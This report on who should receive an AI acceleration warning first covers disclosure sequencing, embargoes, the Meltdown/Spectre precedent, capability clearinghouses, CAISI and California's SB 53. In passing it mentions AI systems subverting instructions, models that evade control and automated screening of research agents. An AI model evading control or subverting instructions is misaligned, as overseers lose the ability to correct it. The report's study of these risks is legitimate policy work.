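# Who Should Be Warned First if AI Progress Accelerates: Governments, Legislatures, Allies, Developers and the Public

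## What is an AI acceleration warning, and who might receive it?

An AI acceleration warning is an evidence-backed statement that the automation of AI research is sharply speeding up AI progress, or is about to. Automation of AI research means that AI systems do the coding, run the experiments and make the decisions involved in developing new AI systems. Most of the evidence for such a warning is inside a handful of companies, so the first to have it will probably be one of those companies, an employee, an auditor with unusual access, or an official one of them has confided in. This report calls that person or organisation the holder. The audiences are the groups the holder could tell: regulators, heads of government, legislatures, allied governments, other AI developers and the public.

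The holder of a warning can tell everyone at the same time, perhaps in different detail (simultaneous disclosure), or tell one audience after another with a delay between them (sequenced disclosure). Early recipients may agree to keep the information to themselves for a period (an embargo). Onward sharing is when the first recipient passes the warning to another audience. The order is hard to undo because a president who hears first has some say over who hears second, and information announced publicly can't be made secret again.

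### How AI research could speed itself up

The worry behind a warning is an intelligence explosion, a dramatic AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set out how one could happen in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so the paper is a fair guide to what people close to the evidence take seriously. They focus on software (algorithms, training data, code) because a better model can contribute to research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories.

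In this loop, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that workforce then builds better AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's do, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate comes from dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) that OpenAI can generate each day by the about 500,000 that a model uses on a research task that would take a person a working day.

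At least four frictions push the other way:

- Easy discoveries run out, so each further step takes more work, and extra researchers duplicate each other's efforts.
- Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and either could run short.
- Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest.
- Some steps simply take time. A large training run can last three months or more.

One number, the "returns to research effort" or r, captures the contest between the loop and the first of these frictions. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, A is the quality of AI software, E is effective research labour, and

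dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all of the research, labour (E) is proportional to software quality (A), so E = kA for some constant k. The growth rate of A is then a constant times A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up as software improves only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is larger than 1.

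- With r below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce can make up for it. Each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last and progress fades.
- With r equal to 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at the same rate.
- With r above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. Progress accelerates for as long as r stays there, which cannot be forever, since computation has physical limits.

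The estimates come from the researchers Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the three gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

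That result is less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress fades. The historical data also come from years when companies were adding computing power very fast. Some of the progress attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make the true r lower. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so the true r could also be higher. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting published authors, which is a rough proxy.

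The 17 months start only at full automation, and only if there is no other bottleneck. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level an intelligence explosion needs, though gains from newer systems are probably getting close. They also concede that it is hard to define exactly when an intelligence explosion has begun. A real warning would therefore be a probability judgement based on noisy indicators, rather than a clear switch from safe to unsafe. A better estimate of r would need data from companies on how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and the computing power that runs AI researchers.

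### What the evidence looks like

One indicator is the share of research work that AI leads. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose to publish its own figure in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The share was 1% in March, according to Chan and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's post directly, and a Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 puts it at under 1% in February, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Both figures can be true, and on either account the rise took about half a year.

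To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and Slack messages of July 2026 and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a six-step scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the top step, AI works with no human involvement, a level Claude had not reached in any of the work. At the step below, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. The obvious weakness of this method is that Claude models graded Claude's own contribution. Soni also reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that automatic screening blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions.

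Handing tasks to Claude saves little time if those tasks were never what held projects up, so the share of work it leads does not measure the speed of progress. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure that speed directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, staffing and computing figures and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

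The estimated doubling in the pace of AI progress is uncertain. Depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, the multiple ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, which AI may handle better than messier research. Even if the pace has doubled, a year of progress would take six months, which is well short of an intelligence explosion. The doubling is still a candidate for a warning because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

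### Why outsiders see so little

Public tests show what an AI model can do but not how much it speeds up the development of the next one, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) points out. Measuring that speedup requires evidence from inside the companies. The tests also mainly cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and choosing among them. Partly because of this gap, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track other things, such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert instructions.

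The public may also be seeing older models than the ones companies use internally. Companies often use a new model in their own research before they release it, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover this internal use poorly or do not specify which indicators a company must report.

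Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, and the hardest to get around. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That concern is serious because proof that research has sped up can include details of how it sped up. Showing the full proof to more people may therefore spread the acceleration the warning is about.

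### Four things a holder can disclose

For this reason it helps to separate four things that "disclosing the evidence" might mean.

The first kind of warning is raw data, such as training curves, internal test results, and staffing and computing records. A competent recipient can use these data to check the claim, but they are also what a competitor would find most useful, so companies rarely share them. In a recent exception, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's curve of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI had published its own curve the month before.

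A summary measure reduces the data to a figure such as 26% or "twice as fast", which is easy to repeat but leaves out detail. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, in which the central estimate was just under two and the company added that it might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. These statements are consistent, but the public one would have left a reader less alarmed. News reports omit still more. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) opened by saying that the company was working around twice as quickly as a year before, with no hint of a range that starts at 1.1.

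A judgement about risk is an interpretation of what the figures mean for safety. Two competent parties can reach different judgements from the same private evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A judgement can also rest on less evidence than its tone implies, and someone who receives only the conclusion cannot tell. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members for its February 2026 report.

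The last and most limited disclosure is only that someone has given a warning. It contains nothing that a rival could copy or that anyone could check, but people learn from it that there is something to ask about. METR's agreement with Anthropic worked a little like this. Anthropic could redact the evidence, but METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted parts.

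The four can be shared separately, and who should hear first can differ for each. A holder could give the raw data to a government testing unit and a summary measure to legislators on the same day, and tell everyone else only that a warning exists.

### The six audiences

What each audience should be told depends on the good or harm it could do with the information. In the table, "regulator" includes government testing bodies that have no formal powers over companies. The American one is CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced AI models.

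| Audience | What it can do | What it needs to know | How it could misuse the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Check the evidence, demand more, restrict a deployment where the law allows | Raw data, or something close, and the methods behind them | Slow every company except a favoured one; leak trade secrets |
| Head of government | Direct agencies, prepare an emergency response, open talks with other states | A risk judgement, its uncertainty, and how much time is left | Keep the warning secret for advantage; claim emergency powers; take over the project |
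| Legislature | Hold hearings, pass laws, check the executive | Summary measures, the risk judgement, and what the executive already knows | Leak for party advantage; rush through unworkable rules |
| Allied government | Prepare its own defences, help to negotiate and verify limits | The risk judgement, with enough data to test it independently | Speed up its own programme; pass secrets on |
| Other developer | Look for the same signs in its own data, slow down, tighten security | Summary measures and safety findings, without the research methods | Copy what worked; race harder |
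| Public | Press for action, prepare, contest abuses of power | The bare fact, summary measures, and a plain account of the uncertainty | Trade on the news; threaten staff; hostile states can read it too |

The head of government has the longest entry in the misuse column because that office commands the most power and an intelligence explosion would add to it. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to the strongest systems could threaten existing institutions, and that automating key state functions could eventually reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

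A government might respond to a warning with classification, securitization or nationalization. Classification legally restricts information to people with security clearance, on national security grounds. Securitization is the political act of presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify emergency measures outside normal politics. Nationalization means that a state takes ownership or operating control of a private AI project. A government can do any one of these without the others. For example, it could classify a warning and take no further action.

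## What is gained and lost by telling audiences in turn?

Telling audiences in turn gives the early ones more time to respond but leaves the later ones with less. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the early audiences do with the time and how fast AI progresses while the others wait.

### The case for a sequence

The most obvious use of the time gained by telling audiences in turn is to check the warning. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks and still left a wide range of estimates. Anyone who warns every audience on the first day asks them to act on a claim almost none of them can test.

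Telling audiences in turn also gives those told first time to prepare defences. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) argues that defenders can stay ahead of a dangerous AI capability only while hostile actors don't know it exists or can't get a system that has it. For an acceleration warning, preparation might mean protecting the company's models from theft and patching computer systems that the next generation of models could attack.

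Telling fewer organisations also makes a leak less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation told has an independent 1% chance of leaking in any given month. The chance of keeping a secret for five months is then about 78% with five organisations (0.99^25) and about 22% with 30 (0.99^150). A leak also matters much less if the holder has shared only the fact of a warning and no raw data.

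### The case against a sequence

Whoever hears first gets to describe the problem to everyone else. If that is a defence ministry, it may describe the problem as a threat from a foreign rival, even if whoever gave the warning was mainly worried about losing control of the technology.

The first recipient may also keep the information from later audiences. A regulator that has promised to brief allies in a month can find reasons to wait, and the original holder has little leverage once the regulator has the evidence. Fixing the dates in advance helps. Keeping the right to tell the next audience directly also helps, unless the government makes the information secret by law.

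If a warning leaks, the people already briefed have had weeks to move their investments, lobby or tighten security, while everyone else gets a fragment of the story with nobody ready to explain it. A leak is probably a worse way for the public to find out than an announcement, though fear of public panic is a common reason for an embargo.

### What a five-month embargo costs

Delay also does more harm when progress is faster. Suppose a company tells a regulator on day 0, allied governments on day 30, other developers on day 60 and the public on day 150. The table shows how much progress has happened by the time each audience hears, measured in days at today's pace. Each figure is the number of calendar days multiplied by the pace of progress relative to today's.

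| Audience | Calendar day | At today's pace | At 3 times today's pace | At 10 times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allied governments | 30 | 30 | 90 | 300 |
| Other developers | 60 | 60 | 180 | 600 |
| Public | 150 | 150 | 450 | 1,500 |

At three times today's pace, the public hears after about 15 months' worth of progress, and at ten times, after more than four years' worth. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses similar multiples in a hypothetical scenario where one generation of AI systems makes a company's research two to three times as fast and the next makes it ten times as fast.

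The table assumes a constant pace for all 150 days. This is a big simplification, because a warning is most likely when the pace is changing. If progress began at three times today's pace and doubled smoothly over the five months, the public would hear after about 650 days of progress instead of 450. If research hit a bottleneck, the figure would be below 450.

The same arithmetic can set the length of an embargo. If people are willing to let 150 days' worth of progress at today's pace pass before the public is told, the embargo can last 150 days at that pace, 50 days if progress is three times as fast, and 15 days if it is ten times as fast. A 77-day review like METR's fits within only the first of these.

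Telling audiences in turn may still be worthwhile, because early audiences also have more to prepare for when progress is fast. But hiring experts, drafting rules and negotiating with allies take time however fast the research goes, although AI may shorten some of this work. Anyone who proposes a long embargo therefore needs to say what the early audiences will finish during it.

### How researchers disclose software flaws

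The best-developed practice of telling people in turn comes from computer security, where it goes by the name of coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Manion (2018), in *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, described it to a US Senate committee. Manion worked at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that had coordinated such disclosures for 30 years. The process normally has five steps:

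1. A researcher finds a flaw in a product.
2. The researcher privately tells the vendor (the company that makes the product) or a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
4. The vendor develops and tests a fix, and the parties plan the announcement.
5. They publish the flaw and the fix, and users install the fix.

The reason for waiting until step 5 is that news of a flaw without a defence mostly helps attackers. According to Manion, this works well between one researcher and one vendor, but nobody has solved the case where many companies share a flaw. In that case, CERT/CC follows the supply chain, first telling companies that can repair the flaw at its source, then companies that build on their products. In rare cases, the coordinator also tells large service providers, operators of critical infrastructure and national response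 teams before the public.

Those who can fix the problem are told first, and political authority has little effect on this order. A government can seldom repair a processor, so it tends to be told late.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of flaws in computer processors, show what can go wrong when audiences are told in turn. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early, which leaves traces in the processor's fast memory. An attacker could use those traces to work out passwords, encryption keys or other data belonging to someone else on the same machine. Customers of shared cloud services were at particular risk.

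Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors in June 2017. It usually gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, but it allowed much longer because these flaws and their fixes were complex, SecurityWeek reported. The companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018. Hints appeared publicly from November, and the developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard only in late December, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*. Outsiders then noticed that operating system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a critical processor flaw. The technology site The Register reported this, and the companies went public on January 3, six days early.

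US-CERT, the federal team that warns the country about computer security problems, found out that same day, as did CERT/CC. By then Intel had reportedly told a group of customers that included Chinese companies, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Senator John Thune, who chaired the Senate commerce committee, said IBM was the only company to report contacting the US government before the disclosure (MeriTalk, *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy*).

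Intel gave two explanations for not telling US authorities about the flaws in its chips. It saw no need to because hackers had not exploited the flaws, according to the Reuters story *Intel did not tell US cyber officials about chip flaws*. In a letter to Congress quoted in Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*, Intel also said it told only companies that could help it make users safer. Both explanations fit the supply-chain approach.

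Manion mentions two further reasons why vendors avoid telling governments, the risk of a leak and concern about fairness. Governments are customers and regulators as well as defenders, and a company that sells worldwide would have to choose which of them to tell. Microsoft's answer was a programme that gives approved governments five days' notice of a disclosure. For Meltdown and Spectre, notice five days before the planned disclosure would have come on January 4, the day after the news broke.

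Congress could only ask questions afterwards. On January 24, the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the chief executives of Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It asked who had proposed the embargo and why, when US-CERT and CERT/CC had heard, and how the secrecy had affected critical infrastructure and other technology companies. Intel replied on January 31 that it had followed standard industry practice, SC Magazine reported. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on July 11, but Intel declined to send a witness. Thune told reporters that the late or missing notifications were "a big mistake", according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process*. Six days later, Thune and Representative Greg Walden, the House committee's chair, wrote to CERT/CC about improving the process. They warned that the risks grow when companies that must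 test patches hear too late, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*.

Manion considered the embargo process "reasonably successful" because competing chipmakers cooperated and large providers protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had tried too hard to prevent an early leak, and that a secret this big was unlikely to last about six months. The embargo also hurt companies that weren't told. The cloud provider DigitalOcean told its customers on January 3 that Intel's embargo had limited its ability to understand the impact. Some fixes caused new problems, which Manion attributes partly to a lack of lead time. An early Microsoft update for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer, and another stopped some machines with AMD processors from starting.

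CERT/CC normally tells more organisations than the chipmakers did. Manion knew of a few leaks by organisations it had told, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, but of none by US-CERT or its sister teams in the US government. Manion represented an organisation that wanted to be told earlier, and a leaker would have gained less from most of those cases than from evidence of an intelligence explosion. Still, the record suggests that a technical government body can be told under embargo without leaking.

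The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some warnings mandatory. From September 11, 2026, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The duty covers flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, so by Intel's account it would not have applied to Meltdown and Spectre.

### Where the analogy fails

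An embargo on news of a software flaw usually ends when a patch is ready. Fully fixing Meltdown and Spectre required new processors, but the companies could still wait for updates that reduced the danger. Acceleration may have no comparable fix, so an embargo would end only when someone decided that society was ready, and a government that preferred silence could always ask for more time. A holder who wants an embargo on an acceleration warning should therefore set an end date at the start.

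Publishing an unpatched software flaw shows attackers where to look. A rival gets far less useful information from learning that AI research has sped up, though the news may encourage it to try harder. The software precedent therefore supports keeping research methods and raw data confidential, but it gives much weaker support for hiding that a warning was issued.

The companies that hear first also have different incentives. A chipmaker that learns of a flaw in its product wants to fix it, while an AI developer that learns of a competitor's speed-up may want one of its own (race models deal with this problem in detail). An accelerating research programme also keeps advancing during an embargo, whereas a processor flaw does not grow, though someone else may discover it.

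### A clearinghouse for dangerous AI capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues adapted the software process to AI in 2024, after interviewing 66 experts. They focused on dual-use capabilities, which pose serious risks to security or public safety but may also have defensive uses. For example, an AI system that finds weaknesses in a power grid's software could help an attacker or the engineers who protect the grid.

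The proposal has three roles. Finders are the developers, outside evaluators such as METR, independent researchers and government testers who discover a capability. A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, receives and sorts their reports. Defenders are the agencies, AI companies and other organisations that can reduce the danger.

The coordinator would send a report on biological weapons to a working group under the Department of Health and Human Services, one on hacking to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and one on nuclear weapons to the National Nuclear Security Administration. The gravest cases, such as threats of hundreds of deaths, would go to the president and the National Security Council. The government could also pass information to affected allies.

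In one of the proposal's hypothetical cases, a company discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure by itself. The company tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find weaknesses and fix them. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

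O'Brien and colleagues estimate that to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year, including $6 million for staff. Reports would leave out model architecture, training data and training techniques, so that a leak would not help competitors. That rule is harder to follow for an acceleration warning, because the evidence can reveal research methods.

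The main benefit for someone with a warning is knowing whom to tell. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, employees worry that their company will let AI do autonomous research that threatens national security, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues suggest a hotline staffed by AI security experts and regular government interviews with company employees. A clearinghouse would give employees, companies and auditors a known contact.

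An acceleration warning would still fit this system poorly. The nearest category is "model autonomy", which covers long-term planning and self-improvement. No existing agency was an obvious lead for it, so O'Brien and colleagues assigned it to a team within the coordinator's own office. The hypothetical cyberattack ends well because CISA and the company can find and patch weaknesses, but a team that learns of a tenfold speed-up has no comparable fix. Several of the experts also warned that a system built around sudden jumps could miss risks that accumulate in small steps. The proposal aims to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of a capability, but it sets no deadline for telling the public.

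### What has become of the proposal

In *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee turned the idea into a request that Congress fund a clearinghouse in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, and require developers to report the results of dangerous-capability tests. The bureau later proposed its own reporting rule. IAPS, the three researchers' institute, asked in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* for a voluntary channel through which individual employees and outside parties could also report.

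Much of this relied on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which made companies report some test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The clearinghouse that the US government eventually created is narrower. It coordinates the search for software flaws, checks that they are real and organises patches. Trump ordered it in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury hosts it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CPO Magazine reports that its platform is a joint project with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC.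 Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Under the same order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a powerful new AI model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The government, which gets access first, chooses those partners together with the developers. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the agency both sets the standard and applies it with no outside check, and that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

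The test measures only how good a model is at cyber operations. A model that made AI research ten times as fast but was no better at hacking would not qualify, and Gold Eagle has no mandate to receive a warning about it.

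## Should a regulator or the head of government hear first?

Gold Eagle doesn't take acceleration warnings, so an American company with one would probably bring it to CAISSI or the White House. Companies in other countries have a similar choice. A British company could go to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the UK government, or to the prime minister's office.

The technical body is more likely to know whether the warning is right. Its staff can read the training curves, rerun some of the tests and notice what the company left out. But if they find the warning convincing, they usually have to persuade someone more powerful to act on it.

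A president or prime minister can act the same day. The White House launched Gold Eagle the month after Trump ordered it, which is quick for a government. But a head of government can't personally check the evidence, and may weigh it against an election, the stock market or a quarrel with the company that supplied it. A leader who learned in March what everyone else learned in August would also have five months to make deals and appointments that nobody else knew to question.

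### What it takes to check a warning

Regulators have no standard test for an intelligence explosion. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a close reading of OpenAI's proposals for federal AI law, points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement (AI development that AI itself speeds up). OpenAI proposes that CAISSI develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

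Until then, a regulator can ask for evidence that would support a judgement. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list some of it:

- how models in internal use score on tests of AI research skill
- what share of the computing power for running models inside the company goes to them
- how long they work without human steering
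- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

They would send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders and give the public summaries. For one item, how internal models relate to public ones, they suggest telling regulators and auditors first and the public after a short delay. One of their reasons is that competitors who see a company shift a lot of computing power to internal use may feel they have to speed up their own research.

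This is a decent argument for telling a regulator first, since a president has no use for most of this detail. But it only holds if the regulator has enough staff. METR's review of Anthropic took a small team 11 weeks, and Khan counts roughly five companies at the frontier. Reviewing each of them once a quarter would take 55 team-weeks of work every 13 weeks, which would require more than four teams working continuously. A regulator with permanent access to company data might be faster, but it would also have to test for hacking and biological weapons risks.

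A regulator may also lack the legal power to act on a warning. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISSI would have to evaluate a model before its release but couldn't block it, and the company could release the model if CAISSI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISSI's capacity allowed. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. Under either proposal, the government's powers could come too late for an acceleration warning, because a company can use a model to speed up its own research long before releasing it.

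### CAISSI in November 2026

The real CAISI is much weaker than the one in these proposals. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the body into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The same article reports that Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, also favors more resources for it. The Republican senator Ted Budd argued for more of its research in a June letter, copied to the White House chief of staff (Budd, 2026).

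CAISI has no permanent head either. In April the administration removed a new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), a senior House Democrat, reports that many people attribute the removal to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, has been acting director since.

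In June the administration reportedly told the unit to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). In July, CAISSI and the British institute still published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but by November the Associated Press found that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun to question the halt in August. Khanna asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to justify the blocked reports and the leadership changes by September 1. The White House also finalised its own framework for testing models in August but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

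Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both to help manage the unit about six months before.

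Critics see a loss of independence and worry that the White House could alter or mute the unit's findings on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official gave The Information a practical reason: coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly, and CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

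Both readings could be right, because a unit can gain influence over a president while losing the ability to contradict one. Greater influence would help if CAISI found a warning convincing and the president was willing to listen. If the president wanted the warning to be wrong or kept quiet, independence would matter more. The Associated Press reported fears that the White House would change findings, but did not report any case where it had. Because the reports are no longer public, outsiders would struggle to detect such a change.

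CAISSI's independence was never very secure, since it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. But telling CAISSI now probably means telling the White House too. The warning could also spread beyond the White House. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

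### What California's regulator may pass on

A regulator may lack clear permission to share a warning. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, is a useful example because it already requires companies to report confidentially on models they use internally.

The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office may give access to the summaries only to staff with a specific need to know.

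The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) exempts these summaries from public records requests on the grounds that publishing them could endanger people or hamper the handling of an incident.

The office or the state attorney general may send reports of safety incidents and reports from employees to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The provision doesn't mention the summaries of risk from internal use, where an acceleration warning is most likely to appear.

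| Type of report | Available through public records requests? | Included in the power to pass reports on? | Included in yearly anonymised reports to the Legislature and governor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's summary of risk from internal use | No | No | No |
| Employee's report | No | Yes | Yes, from 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | No | Yes | Yes, from 2027 |

SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid the office to pass the summaries on to the governor. Lawyers could argue that the governor's staff sometimes have a need to know, or that legislators left the summaries out on purpose when they listed the other two types of report. Until this is settled, a company can't assume that the governor will hear what it tells the office.

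Oddly, an employee's report could therefore reach the governor or the federal government when the company's own summary of the same danger might not. The law protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't list legislators or journalists, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

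The summary might also leave out the acceleration. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A company could honestly report that it sees no such risk and never mention that its research has tripled in speed. Charnock and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify what companies should disclose about internal deployments. They propose reporting test scores at every major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner, which would also shorten the wait. If progress tripled in speed, a quarterly summary could arrive after as much progress as nine months would bring at today's pace.

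Even this channel might not last. OpenAI wants Congress to copy state laws such as SB 53 into federal law and then override the state versions. Khan warns that if Congress overrides them before CAISSI has working methods, there will be a period with no state system and no functioning federal one.

### Why governments may need to know early

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the strongest case for telling a government quickly. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, but the argument requires only that governments might want a halt later and would regret having lost the ability to impose it.

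The plan Barnett wants to keep possible starts with a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. States would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that undermines the limit, and check that other states did the same. This could work because training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, though running the finished model may take only a few.

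Automating AI research would make the plan much harder. Restrictions on research are easier to enforce while relatively few people can advance the frontier, since a government can keep track of them. Tracking people would no longer work if AI systems did the research. Faster research would also reduce the number of chips needed for training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

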